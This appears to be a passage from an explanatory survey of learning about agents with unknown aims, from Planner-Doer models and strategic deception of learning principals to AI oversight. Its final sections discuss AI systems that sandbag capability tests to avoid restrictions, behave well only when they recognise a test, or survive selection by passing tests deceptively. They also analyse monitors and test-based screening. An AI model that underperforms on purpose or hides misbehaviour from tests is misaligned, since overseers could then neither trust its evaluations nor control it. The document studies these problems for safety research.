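Here R is the gross interest rate and σ measures the person's aversion to risk. When σ = 1, the formula reduces to ŝ = δ. At δ = 0.9, a person with $100,000 would put $90,000 into illiquid assets and leave $10,000 to spend.

Suppose that the usefulness of spending is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5 times its average, and that the Doer always wants to spend 1/θ times what the Planner would like. A Doer with θ = 0.5 wants to spend about $10,500 even when spending is least useful, so he spends the full $10,000 every period. A Doer with θ = 0.8 wants to spend only about $6,600 at such times, and he leaves some of the money unspent in about 28% of periods. The limit fully binds the first Doer but leaves the second some choice,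 as the bank's minimum did with its managers.

Ali shows that this works for every type in the savings model, so FCD holds. By Theorem 6, learning is therefore adequate for all the initial beliefs and discount factors Ali considers, even if the Planner sees only how much the Doer spent, not how useful the spending was. The Planner eventually buys the same proportion of illiquid assets as he would if he understood his temptation perfectly, but he does not recover what he lost by saving too little or too much in the meantime. Ali extends the result to a Planner who can also dictate an exact amount of spending, provided that σ is at least 1.

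In the second problem, the Planner can make the Doer complete a task by exerting willpower. The task is worth b, and skipping it gives leisure worth s, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Exerting willpower lowers the Planner's payoff by s/θ, so a Planner with a higher type θ loses less. The Planner can also remove the choice in advance. The Doer then completes the task without any willpower, and the Planner earns b.

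A Planner who knows the type and keeps the choice open will use willpower only when s is below θb ÷ (θ + 1). His average payoff is then

½ × (1 + θb² ÷ (θ + 1))

This exceeds b when θ is above (2b − 1) ÷ (1 − b)². (The article prints this fraction upside down, but the inequality in Ali's appendix gives the version here.) With b = 0.6, the threshold is 1.25. Keeping the choice open earns 0.62 if the type is 2 and 0.59 if the type is 1, while removing the choice earns 0.60 for either type.

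Theorem 7 shows that if every possible type is above the threshold, the Planner always keeps the choice open and learning is adequate. It also shows that if some types are below the threshold, FCD fails, because the Planner can deal with them only by removing the choice, which binds all the other types too. In the example with types 1 and 2, a short-sighted Planner will permanently remove the choice if he thinks the chance of type 2 is below one third.

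Willpower uses up a resource each time, whereas the spending limit in the savings problem only removes flexibility. The Planner also learns less from using willpower. He decides how much to use after he knows the value of leisure, and if it is enough for two different types, both complete the task and he can't tell them apart. Ali therefore has to assume that the Planner also gets some indication of how easily his willpower succeeded.

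### How much depends on the premises

Partial restrictions don't help a principal that is unsure of the circumstances its agent faces. In the earlier variant of the running example, a bad agent with low costs was indistinguishable from a good agent with high costs. Offering a prize does not reveal which one the principal faces, because for any prize x up to 0.86, both act with probability 0.14 + x. The ideal prize is 0.56 for the bad agent and 0.07 for the good one, so the principal cannot tell which to offer.

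Knowing the direction of the agent's bias matters most for menus. Suppose the branch manager might be far too cautious and always want a reserve 0.6 higher than the bank does, up to the maximum of 1. A minimum of 0.5 would not restrain him, and the bank's average loss would be 0.216, compared with 0.083 if it dictated the amount. The bank could instead allow anything between 0.45 and 0.55. Compared with dictating the amount, this would add only 0.0025 to its loss with a manager strongly biased in either direction, and would reduce the loss by about 0.023 with an unbiased one. Ali's theorem does not cover this case, but the example suggests that a principal can sometimes manage without knowing the direction of the bias if it can vary its restrictions in small steps.

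The ranking of the types can fail if agents differ in more than one way. Ali assumes that incentives push every type in the same direction. An agent that resented the prize might act only at costs below 0.10 when offered 0.56, which would earn the principal 0.065. The contract earns the principal 0.045 more than an order does with an ordinary bad agent, but 0.135 less with a resentful one. If these are the only possibilities, a short-sighted principal returns to the trap by giving an order whenever it puts the chance of resentment above 25%.

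A principal can also leave the true type out of its beliefs. Suppose it considers only types 0.2 and 0.9, but the agent's type is 0.5. At a prize of 0.56, this agent acts in 91% of periods, and its first refusal convinces the principal that the type is 0.2. The principal then keeps the prize at 0.56 forever, although the ideal is 0.35. It loses 0.022 per period as a result, but still does better than it would by giving orders. Ali spreads the initial belief over a continuous range of types, which avoids this problem only if the true type lies within the range.

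Some evidence suggests that people update their beliefs as the model requires. *Learning about One's Self* reports an experiment in which participants decided how much to work on a task on two fixed dates. In the week before each date, they predicted their effort and said how they would like to commit themselves. They were initially naive about their bias towards the present, but they learned from the first date as Bayes' rule prescribes. The experiment had only two dates, so it tests a single round of learning and not the long run that Ali's theorems describe.

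A restriction that is not reliably enforced provides less protection and weaker evidence about the agent. If the friend holding the gym-goer's deposit pays out the prize after half of his missed visits, a prize of 0.56 has the same effect as a prize of 0.28. A bad agent then acts in 42% of periods instead of 70%. A principal that knows about the leniency can double the prize to compensate, but one that does not will misjudge the agent. Ali acknowledges that people may also avoid commitments that would work, because making one shows others that they have a problem or because committing itself takes self-control.

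The assumption that the agent is myopic matters even in the simplest bond contract. At a prize of 0.56, a good agent gains about 0.69 per period by its own reckoning, compared with about 0.25 at the prize of 0.07 that the principal would offer if it knew the agent's type. A good agent that looked ahead could wait for a period when the cost was close to 1, give up about 0.2 by refusing, and be taken for a bad agent from then on, so a refusal would no longer prove that the agent was bad.

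## Agents that act strategically while being observed

The results so far assume a myopic agent, which ignores how its present behaviour affects later restrictions. A *strategic agent* takes this effect into account. It may give up something now to mislead the principal about its preferences and be treated better later. The principal can still collect as many observations as it likes, but the agent chooses its behaviour knowing how the principal will use those observations.

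### Imitating another type

Suppose the running example lasts only two periods. The principal starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the agent is good, and will leave the agent free in the second period only if the odds are then at least 2.63 to 1. Nothing follows the second period, so an agent left free in it does whatever suits it best.

A bad agent values the benefit of the activity at only 0.14. By that valuation, it gains about 0.01 per period when free and loses 0.36 under an order, because the average cost is 0.5. Staying free in the second period is therefore worth 0.37 to it. Suppose it discounts that period by a factor of γ = 0.9 and expects to stay free if it acts now but to be ordered if it refuses. Acting now then brings it an extra 0.33, so it acts at any cost below 0.47 instead of 0.14. An order reduces a good agent's payoff much less, so its threshold rises only from 0.63 to 0.69.

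| Probability that a free agent acts | Bad type | Good type |
|---|---|---|
| First period, myopic agent | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| First period, strategic agent | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Second period, either agent | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The principal can work all this out but cannot undo it. An action now raises the odds that the agent is good from 4 to only 5.9, and a refusal lowers them to 2.3. The principal therefore leaves the agent free after an action and gives an order after a refusal, as the agent expected. The average evidence from a good agent falls from 0.64 nats to 0.10, and a bad agent is free in the second period 47% of the time instead of 14%.

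The principal still earns more over the two periods than it would from a myopic agent, about 0.453 compared with 0.430. The prospect of an order makes the bad agent work in the first period, and the gain from that work exceeds the loss from having worse information in the second.

Over a longer relationship, a bad agent may copy the good type's rule exactly and act whenever the cost is below 0.63. By its own preferences it then earns −0.11 per period, much better than −0.36. If exposure would mean permanent orders, a patient bad agent would rather keep imitating. Both types then produce the same records, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after a thousand periods. The principal loses nothing while the imitation lasts, but it does lose when it uses the record to predict what the agent will do once the agent no longer gains from imitating, for example in the last period or in a decision with much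 higher stakes.

An agent may also pretend to be worse than it is, as a good agent might do to keep the large prize in a bond contract. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes a buyer with the same incentive. In each round, a seller of advertising space sets a price for the same buyer. Suppose the space is worth 1 to her and the price is 0.8. If she accepts, the price stays the same, and if she refuses, it falls to 0.3 in the next round. Over two rounds, accepting both times earns her 0.2 + 0.2γ, where γ is her discount factor, while refusing once earns her 0.7γ. She does better to refuse if γ is above 0.4. Amin and colleagues cite Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), who found evidence of such behaviour in real auctions for search advertising, where it reduced the seller's revenue.

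### Announced policies and regret

Computer scientists study this problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader (the principal) announces a policy and a follower (the agent) sees it and responds. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax authority that sets its audit rules before it sees any returns. If the principal doesn't know the agent's payoffs, it has to find the best policy by trying different ones over many rounds.

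*Regret* measures how much the principal loses by having to learn. *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024) defines it as how much less the principal earned than it would have with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and used throughout. If a principal earns 40 in 100 rounds and the best fixed policy would have earned 55, its regret is 15. A method has "no regret" if the average regret per round approaches 0. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Having no regret is similar to learning adequately but weaker, because the principal may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

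Ordinary regret can be low even when a strategic agent is misleading the principal. Amin and colleagues describe a buyer who accepts only very low prices. If the space is worth 0.8 to her and she refuses anything above 0.1, the seller soon learns to charge 0.1 and earns about 100 in 1,000 rounds. Given her recorded responses, no other fixed price would have earned more, so the seller's regret is close to 0. An honest buyer would have paid nearly 800. Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret* as the difference between what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer and what the seller actually earned, which is about 700 in this case.

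### What an honest agent reveals

The principal may be unable to learn even from an honest agent. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that always gives its true best response to the announced policy. The agent's type changes at random from round to round, and the principal does not know how common each type is or what it wants. Earlier work on these games assumed that the principal knew every type's payoffs, much as Ali's principal knows how each type would behave.

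If the principal sees only the agent's actions, no method works well in every such game. To prove this, Bollini and colleagues construct a very large family of games. In each game, only one of the agent's actions benefits the principal, and the agent takes it only if the principal's policy falls in one small region. Outside that region, the principal sees the same responses in every game, so it has to search for the region blindly. When each payoff takes L bits to write down, the regret can reach the order of 2^(2L). With 32-bit payoffs, this is about 18 billion billion.

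The principal does far better if it also learns the agent's type after each round. For this case, Bollini and colleagues give a method whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The method estimates how common each type is and works out which action each common type takes under each policy. It discards policies that clearly perform too poorly, then repeats the process with a stricter standard.

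The negative result describes a worst case, in which a policy that narrowly misses the right region is no better than one that misses it by far. Many problems are easier. In the running example, a slightly larger prize makes the agent slightly more likely to act, so the principal learns something about nearby prizes from each trial. Haghtalab and colleagues also find a fast method for a defender who divides guards among n targets and faces a single honest attacker with fixed aims. The number of trials it needs grows roughly in proportion to n, whereas the best earlier guarantee grew with n³.

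### Faking a set of preferences

An agent that responds honestly may be worse off later. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, gives the example of an advertiser whose bidding software learns which bids pay best. Suppose a slot is worth either 0.2 or 0.4 to the advertiser. The platform charges 0.3 for a while, and the software learns to bid high only if the slot is worth 0.4. The platform can then tell the value from the bids, and it charges just below that value from that point on. Okumura proves that a principal can take almost all of the agent's surplus in this way from any software that has no regret in the ordinary sense.

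Okumura designs software to prevent this. It starts with a short trial period in which it behaves the same way whatever the advertiser's type. It then keeps checking whether the platform's terms still look stable, and stops trading for good if they appear to be responding to its behaviour. With this software, each type of advertiser earns in the long run at least as much as it would have if the platform had offered one fixed menu, chosen to maximise revenue given the platform's initial beliefs.

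Besides concealing its type, an agent can behave consistently as if it had different payoffs. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) study this strategy in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. Their simplest example is equivalent to a firm that divides a profit of 1 with a contractor. The firm announces the share it will keep. If the contractor turns down the job, the firm earns nothing and he earns 0.1 elsewhere. An honest contractor accepts any offer of at least 0.1, so the firm learns to keep 0.9. But if he turns down everything below 0.9, the firm concludes that he has a very good alternative and learns to keep 0.1.

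Birmpas and colleagues show that an agent can lead the principal to any outcome that gives the principal at least its *maximin value*, the most the principal can guarantee itself however the agent responds. The firm's maximin value is 0, because the contractor can always refuse.

The crudest way for an agent to steer the principal towards the policy it wants is to give the worst possible response to every other policy. This could give the agent away, since its responses might not fit any real set of payoffs. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that the agent can always find payoffs that explain all its responses and lead the principal to the same outcome. A computer can find the best such payoffs in a reasonable time, even in large games.

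Full binding limits how much the principal can lose to such an agent's deception. In the running example, the principal can always order the activity and earn 0.200, whatever preferences the agent pretends to have.

This work assumes that the agent knows the principal's payoffs, but *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can learn to deceive the principal without that knowledge. The agent reports one invented set of payoffs after another and observes which policy the principal adopts in response to each. The number of reports it needs to find the best deception grows only moderately with the size of the game. The result requires the principal to take each report at face value, as an online platform might if one customer opened many accounts. The agent must also be able to ask about a particular outcome when the principal has several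 equally good policies, and the paper leaves open what happens if it can't.

Once the agent has settled on its invented payoffs, it always acts according to them. Chen and colleagues say the principal will find this deception almost impossible to detect in many cases. They also cite a 2019 result by Gan and colleagues that finding the best countermeasure to suspected deception is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

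### Using information late

The principal can make deception unprofitable by waiting before it uses what it observes. Suppose the agent discounts by γ and can gain at most 1 per period from better treatment. If its behaviour today has no effect on the principal's policy until D periods later, the most it can gain by misleading the principal is

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D ÷ (1 − γ)

An agent never gives up more today than it expects to gain later. If that gain is delayed long enough, the agent therefore behaves almost like a myopic one.

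| Agent's discount factor | Largest possible gain if the principal reacts next period | Delay that keeps the gain below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 66 periods |
| 0.99 | 99 | 917 periods |

With these delays, the principal can easily tell a bad agent from a good one in the running example, because the bad agent stops acting at a cost between 0.13 and 0.15 and the good one at a cost between 0.62 and 0.64.

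Haghtalab and colleagues generalise this idea. The principal uses a delay to make the agent nearly honest, and a learning method that tolerates the small dishonesty that remains. Designing such a method can be difficult. A nearly honest buyer behaves as if her valuation were slightly different, which does little harm. But an attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets may switch from one to the other, which can change the defender's payoff a great deal. The learning method therefore has to allow for badly misleading responses near such switching points.

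The simplest way to create a delay is to run D copies of a learning method in turn, each acting once every D rounds. No copy learns from the others, so this can multiply the regret by D. A better way is to divide the rounds into blocks and revise the policy only between them. The agent could still gain by misbehaving just before a revision, so Haghtalab and colleagues alternate between two copies of the method. The data from one block then have no effect until the next block is over. Alternating at most doubles the regret of the block method.

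Amin and colleagues have the seller first try every price for a number of rounds and then, for the rest of the phase, charge the price that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie in the later rounds, because her choices there don't affect future prices. If she lies during the test, she misses purchases she would have liked to make, and she misses more of them when the test is longer. The seller therefore tests for longer than it would need to for statistical reasons alone.

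Delay also lowers the principal's payoff. In the running example, leaving a bad agent free for 66 periods lowers it by about 7 in total, and 917 periods would lower it by about 103. Delay also removes the threat that made the bad agent work in the two-period example. While the principal waits, the agent acts in about 14% of periods instead of 47%. A principal that mainly wants good behaviour now may prefer to react quickly and learn less.

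The agent must also believe that the principal will wait. A principal that has seen clear signs of a bad agent would like to bind it at once, and an agent that expects this will go back to hiding its type. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the principal commits to its method in advance and that the agent knows the method. They picture a third party that withholds the information from the principal until the delay is over.

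Some agents may not take a new announcement at face value. In Hebbar and Langbort's model, agents respond to an average of the principal's past and current policies. The principal can still achieve no regret if the agents' memory is limited, but the model assumes that the principal knows the payoffs of every possible type and learns each agent's type after the round.

### Why the principal must be more patient

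In the models of Amin and colleagues and of Haghtalab and colleagues, the principal gives equal weight to every round while the agent discounts. The delay would be of little use if both discounted at the same rate. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the periods after a 66-period delay would account for only 0.1% of the total weight in the principal's payoff, so the principal would have almost nothing to gain from what it had learned. That share rises to 52% if the principal's discount factor is 0.99, and to 94% if it is 0.999.

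Making both parties more patient doesn't help. If each has a discount factor of 0.99, the delay must be 917 periods, and the periods after it carry only 0.01% of the total weight.

Some problems don't require keeping the agent's gain below 0.01. In the running example, freedom is worth at most 0.37 per period to a bad agent. Suppose the principal can accept the bad agent acting at costs up to 0.34, still well below the good type's threshold. A delay of 28 periods is then enough at γ = 0.9, but the periods after the delay still make up only 5% of the total for an equally patient principal. Ali's theorem on patience requires only the principal to be patient, because the agent is myopic. With a strategic agent, the principal's patience relative to the agent's also matters.

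Amin and colleagues prove that every pricing method faces this difficulty, not only those that use a delay. They measure the buyer's patience by her *horizon*, the sum of her discount weights over all rounds. For any pricing method, when goods are worth at most 1, there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least one twelfth of this horizon. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is at most 100, however many rounds there are, so this minimum is at most about 8. If the buyer does not discount, her horizon equals the number of rounds, so the seller loses at least one twelfth per round on average, however long it learns.

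The seller could still learn such a buyer's valuations quickly by choosing every price at random, because she would then have no reason to lie. But as soon as the seller used this knowledge to set prices, she would have a reason to answer differently.

Amin and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that buyers in their market are less patient than the seller. Advertisers want to reach people who have just looked at their products, and the value of doing so fades quickly, while the seller can wait for its revenue. Haghtalab and colleagues add that an agent may discount future rewards because it isn't sure it will take part in later rounds. An agent that expects to leave soon is therefore easier to learn about than one that expects to stay. Chen and colleagues liken their setting to the opposite case, in which a patient agent studies a less patient principal and then exploits what it has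 learned.

### A method for far-sighted agents

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) presents the most general of these methods. The principal knows neither its own payoff function nor the agent's. In each round it sees its own payoff and the agent's report of its type, but not the agent's actions. Although the agent looks ahead and may lie, the principal's strategic regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, which Wu and colleagues describe as near optimal.

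The method first uses a delay to make the agent almost myopic. The principal then varies the terms it offers and watches how the agent's reports change. Each test narrows the range of payoffs the agent could have. Finally, the principal considers only policies that the agent would follow even if the payoff estimates were somewhat wrong, and chooses the one it expects to benefit from most.

The result depends on the agent discounting the future, though the principal need not know by how much. It also requires the agent to draw a new type at random in every round and report something about it. Such a type is closer to the day's cost in the running example than to a fixed hidden preference. The agent's valuation of the outcomes in each case stays fixed, and the principal learns it. The reports help to explain why this principal succeeds when the one that saw only actions failed, and Wu and colleagues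 credit their good result partly to the extra information they provide.

### False reputations that wear away

A well-known result in game theory suggests that a principal may not need a special method, because an agent cannot keep up a false reputation forever. The result comes from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003), published in *Econometrica* in 2004. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two actions without the principal seeing which, and the principal decides how to treat the agent. The table gives the agent's payoff first and then the principal's, with labels added for illustration.

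| | Principal trusts the agent | Principal does not trust the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, an ordinary agent does better by being careless, whatever the principal does, so the principal doesn't trust it and each earns 1. When the game is repeated, the same agent faces a new principal in each round, who sees a public record containing only noisy signs of how careful the agent was. If there is a small chance that the agent is a different type that is always careful, an ordinary agent can imitate that type and earn 2 in each round in which the principal trusts it.

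Cripps and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent's imitation of the careful type eventually fails. In every Nash equilibrium, where each party's strategy is a best response to the others', the principals' belief that the ordinary agent is the careful type converges to 0 with probability 1.

If the principals never found out what kind of agent they faced, their belief would eventually settle, and one more bad sign would hardly change it. The agent could then be careless once with almost no harm to its reputation. It would have the same reason to be careless repeatedly, and the rising share of bad signs would reveal what it was. This argument depends on noise, even though noise slows down learning about a myopic agent. If the principals saw every action perfectly, a single lapse would expose the agent at once, and the fear of exposure could keep it careful forever.

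The theorem has several conditions. Every sign must be possible after every action, so that no single observation proves a lapse. The long-run frequencies of the signs must reveal how the agent behaves, whatever the principal does, a condition that full binding would violate. The principal must have one best response to the careful type's behaviour, and that behaviour must not be something the ordinary agent would choose in a single round. The agent's type must also never change. If an organisation with a good record might get a new manager at any time, it can keep rebuilding its reputation. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations that last in practice depend on a source of new uncertainty like this. They also extend the result, under further conditions, to a single principal that stays for the whole relationship.

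The theorem does not establish how long the principals will have to wait. Suppose careful work leads to a complaint in 10% of rounds and careless work in 50%, and the ordinary agent is careless in one round out of 20. The ordinary agent then draws complaints in 12% of rounds, compared with 10% for the careful type. If the principals are 99% sure that the agent is the careful type, one complaint lowers their confidence only to 98.8%. Even if they know exactly how often an ordinary agent would be careless, they need about 2,200 rounds with such an agent, on average, before their confidence falls to 50%.

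A more patient agent can make its reputation last longer. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a sufficiently patient agent in this position can expect an average payoff close to the 2 it would earn by being careful and trusted in every round. Cripps and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because such an agent may be careful for a very long time before its reputation disappears. The theorem holds for any fixed degree of patience below 1, but a principal that meets the agent early may never see that happen.

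The principal benefits from the agent's care during this time, so slow exposure does little harm if the stakes stay the same. The theorem assumes constant stakes, since the players repeat the same game in every round. An agent that expects one decision to be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones could be careful until that decision and careless only then. The theorem also gives no protection if the agent can tell which rounds the principal observes, as an AI system might if it recognised a test, because the agent can then be careless only in the other rounds.

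## Testing and restricting AI systems with unknown aims

An overseer can run an AI system thousands of times, give it invented tasks before any real ones, and reset its memory between runs. But some assumptions of the learning models are less safe for AI systems than for people, especially the assumption that observed behaviour predicts later behaviour.

### Which assumptions hold for an AI system

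The principal in the running example gave up on some good agents because testing them was too costly. A bad decision on an invented task harms nobody, so a trial uses little more than computing time, and the principal has no reason to stop after one refusal. Twenty observations of a free agent provide at least 10 nats of evidence on average, enough to multiply the odds in favour of the true type by about 22,000.

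Resetting an agent's memory between runs helps against strategic agents. An agent that remembers its record can work out how good its reputation is and when a lapse would do it little harm. Without that memory, it has to follow the same rule in the first run and the thousandth, unless it can work out from the task which run it is in.

Ali's Planner knows that the Doer is tempted to do too little. An AI system may do too little, such as refusing harmless requests, or too much, such as taking steps nobody authorised. An upper limit on its actions restrains only the second kind of error.

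Retraining creates a further difficulty because Ali's results depend on the system's type never changing. Suppose a principal is 99% sure that a system is good, and each update has a 5% chance of turning a good system bad. Without new evidence, the principal's confidence should fall to 94% after one update and to 59% after ten. Old test results are still accurate about the system as it was when tested, but an update may have changed its type since then.

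Retraining can also select for bad systems that pass tests. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate systems are bad, and half of the bad ones behave well whenever they recognise a test. A developer that discards every system that fails a test is left with 80 good systems and 10 bad ones, and further tests of the same kind will not find those 10. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that this selection can produce apparently strategic behaviour in a system that does not understand its situation. A principal therefore can't rule out misleading test results by showing that the system doesn't plan ahead.

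### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues study a principal that knows neither what an AI system wants nor what it can do. "Wants" need only mean that the system's choices are consistent enough to predict. The principal tests the system and then decides what to permit. A system can pass a test only if it has the ability being tested, but it can fail on purpose. The paper cites experiments in which language models deliberately did badly after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

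In the paper's permissions example, the principal sets an upper limit on the system's actions. Suppose, for illustration, that a system rents servers for computing jobs. Each job is equally likely to need any number of servers from 0 to 100, and only the system observes that number. A biased system prefers to rent a fixed number more than the job needs. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the number rented and the number needed. This has the same structure as the earlier example of the bank and its branch manager, except that the principal sets a maximum instead of a minimum.

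If the principal knew that the system wanted b more servers than each job needed, with b no more than 50, the best limit would be 100 − b servers. A lower limit would leave too many large jobs short of servers, and a higher one would allow too much waste.

Now suppose the principal has one of two systems, with equal probability. The weaker one can manage at most 80 servers and the stronger one at most 100. One is unbiased and the other always wants 50 servers too many.

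| | Stronger system is unbiased | Stronger system is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Best limit for the weaker system, if known | 50 | 80 |
| Best limit for the stronger system, if known | 100 | 50 |
| Average loss with full knowledge | 417 | 430 |
| Average loss with tests | 417 | 539 |
| Average loss with one limit of 65 for both | 539 | 539 |

If the stronger system is the unbiased one, the principal can test whether a system can manage more than 80 servers and raise the limit to 100 if it passes. The weaker system would like the higher limit but can't pass, and the stronger one has no reason to fail on purpose, so the principal does as well as if it knew which system it had.

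If the stronger system is the biased one, the principal would like to set a lower limit for a system that passes the test. The stronger system would then fail on purpose to get a limit of 80 instead of 50. To prevent this, the principal must set the limit for passing at least as high as the limit for failing. Since it would prefer a lower limit for passing, the best it can do is set the two limits equal, which makes the test useless.

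Bergemann and colleagues prove the same for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias falls as capability rises, tests give the principal the same payoff as full knowledge would. If bias rises with capability, tests are no better than a single limit. In mixed cases, the best limit rises with capability in some ranges and stays flat in others. Where several types share a limit, its distance from the maximum of 100 is the root mean square of their biases. For biases of 0 and 50, that distance is about 35, which gives the limit of 65. The paper considers only upper limits, which are not always the best restriction but came close in simulations.

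The published safety policies of AI developers require stricter safeguards for more capable systems. The result implies that if a low score on a capability test brings more freedom, a capable system with aims of its own has a reason to score low. Whether the principal can avoid this depends on how bias varies with capability, which the model assumes the principal already knows. A capability test can't reveal this relationship, because it measures the system's abilities and not its aims.

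### Average bias and uncertainty about bias

In a second example, Bergemann and colleagues assume that every system is fully capable and only its bias is unknown. The biases have an average b̄ and a variance σ². On a scale where the largest job needs 1 instead of 100, the best limit is

1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

as long as no possible bias exceeds this limit. A single limit is again as good as any menu of limits, because each system would choose the item that suited it.

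In the formula, average bias and uncertainty about the bias are interchangeable. The limit should be about 72 both for a system with a known bias of 28 servers too many and for one whose bias is equally likely to be zero or 40 too many. Without a limit, the average loss is about 800 in both cases. With the limit, it is about 498 for the first system and 436 for the second. The loss is lower for the second because the limit mostly restrains the version with a bias of 40, while the unbiased version makes good use of its freedom.

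Reducing the average bias makes reducing uncertainty more valuable, and vice versa. Suppose the spread is 10 servers on either side of the average. If the average bias is 10, eliminating the spread lowers the loss from 154 to 87. If the average bias is 40, eliminating the spread raises the loss from 726 to 747, because the principal loses the chance of getting a system with a bias of only 30.

The last result compares a training method that yields biases of 30 or 50 with one that always yields 40. It doesn't count against studying a system, even though Bergemann and colleagues describe a small spread as "interpretability". A principal that studied its own system and found out whether the bias was 30 or 50 could set a separate limit for each, which would reduce its average loss from 726 to 687.

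A principal might also leave the restrictions to a second AI, which can diagnose the first one's bias but has a bias of its own. Suppose this monitor wants 10 servers too many, and the system it oversees wants either the right number or 30 too many. If the chance that the system is biased is below about 9%, the principal does best to let the monitor only approve or reject the system. Between 9% and 12%, the monitor should set limits. Above 12%, the monitor should design the system's rewards. It will then induce the system to rent 10 servers too many every time, but this is better than a substantial risk of 30 too many.

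These permissions models are static. The principal can treat a system's record during a trial period as a test, but it decides in advance how to use that record and never revises the permissions after seeing how the system uses them. They therefore describe a single round of the problem that Ali's principal faces repeatedly. Bergemann and colleagues leave for later work both the repeated version and systems that are unsure whether they are being tested.

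### Tests that the system cannot recognise

If a misaligned system always knows when it faces a test, it can behave well until the principal deploys it on real tasks. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what happens if the system can't tell tests from real tasks. The principal runs N tests that look exactly like the real task and resets the system's memory after each. The principal deploys the system only if it behaves well in all of them. An aligned system always behaves well. A misaligned one must choose a single probability p of behaving well and apply it to every task, test or real.

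Suppose a misaligned system gains 1 by misbehaving on the real task, loses 1 by behaving well on it, and gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. If it always misbehaves, it fails the test and gets 0. If it always behaves well, it is deployed and loses 1. With one test, its expected payoff is the chance of deployment multiplied by what it then expects to gain:

p × [(1 − p) − p] = p × (1 − 2p)

This is largest at p = 0.25. In general, if misbehaving on the real task is worth R to the system, the best probability is N ÷ (N + 1) × R ÷ (R + 1).

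| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well on each task | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 45.5% | 0.04% |

With more tests, a misaligned system behaves well more often on each one, but it also has more chances to fail, and it is always less likely to pass them all. Chen and colleagues call this *screening*. Suppose the principal gains 1 from good behaviour on the real task, loses 1 from bad behaviour, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Its expected gain from deploying the system untested is 0. One test raises this to 0.44, and three tests raise it to 0.49. The maximum is 0.50, which it would get by deploying only aligned systems.

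The same uncertainty can also improve the behaviour of misaligned systems after deployment, an effect the paper calls *disciplining*. Suppose misbehaving on the real task is worth 4 to the system instead of 1. It would then accept deployment even if it had to behave well almost 80% of the time. The principal can run many tests, set a cutoff slightly below 80%, and deploy any system that behaves well in at least that share of them. A misaligned system will aim just above the cutoff, and because it can't tell tests from real work, it will behave well just as often after deployment. The principal gets about 0.6 from a misaligned system and 1 from an aligned one, or 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 from screening alone.

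Disciplining works only if the principal keeps to its announced cutoff. A misaligned system that behaves well 80% of the time is still worth deploying, so a principal that was free to abandon the cutoff would deploy it even after poor results. A system that expected this would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment the principal's payoff can never exceed what it would get by deploying only aligned systems. Screening still works without commitment, because with enough tests the principal can reach or approach that payoff.

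A principal that can't reset the system's memory could instead hide the number of tests. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. In the first numerical case, a misaligned system does best to misbehave on the first task, and the principal catches it 99% of the time. But when the number is 0, the principal has to deploy a system it has never tested. If the principal would back out at that point, the scheme fails, and Chen and colleagues show that the tests are then worthless in any equilibrium. Besides saving effort, the ability to reset memory therefore lets a principal that cannot bind itself still learn something from tests.

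A system may also have clues about whether a task is real. Screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the system might see on a real task also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. Suppose real tasks always look realistic, and so do 5% of tests. A misaligned system can then recognise the other 95% as tests, and it loses nothing by behaving perfectly on them. In the first numerical case, about 60% of misaligned systems now pass ten tests, instead of 0.04%. With 200 tests, about ten of which look realistic, the share falls to 0.2%. If no test looks realistic, adding more tests makes no difference.

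Running hundreds of tests creates another problem if aligned systems sometimes make mistakes. An aligned system that makes a mistake in 2% of tests will pass ten in a row 82% of the time, but 200 in a row only 2% of the time. The principal would have to tolerate some failures, and a misaligned system could exploit that tolerance. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that aligned systems never make mistakes and that the principal can always recognise bad behaviour in a test. They note that the second assumption is more plausible for a mathematical proof than for long, complicated work, which is also harder to simulate.

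The model also leaves out retraining. A misaligned system may be less willing to behave well if it expects a successor with similar aims to be deployed after it fails. But the scheme works better if the system's aims are less extreme than the model assumes. If the system would rather be deployed and behave well than not be deployed, the principal can induce it to behave well every time.

### How well models recognise tests

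According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, but even the best did worse than a simple human baseline. The same work warns that a model may look safer partly because it recognises that someone is testing it.

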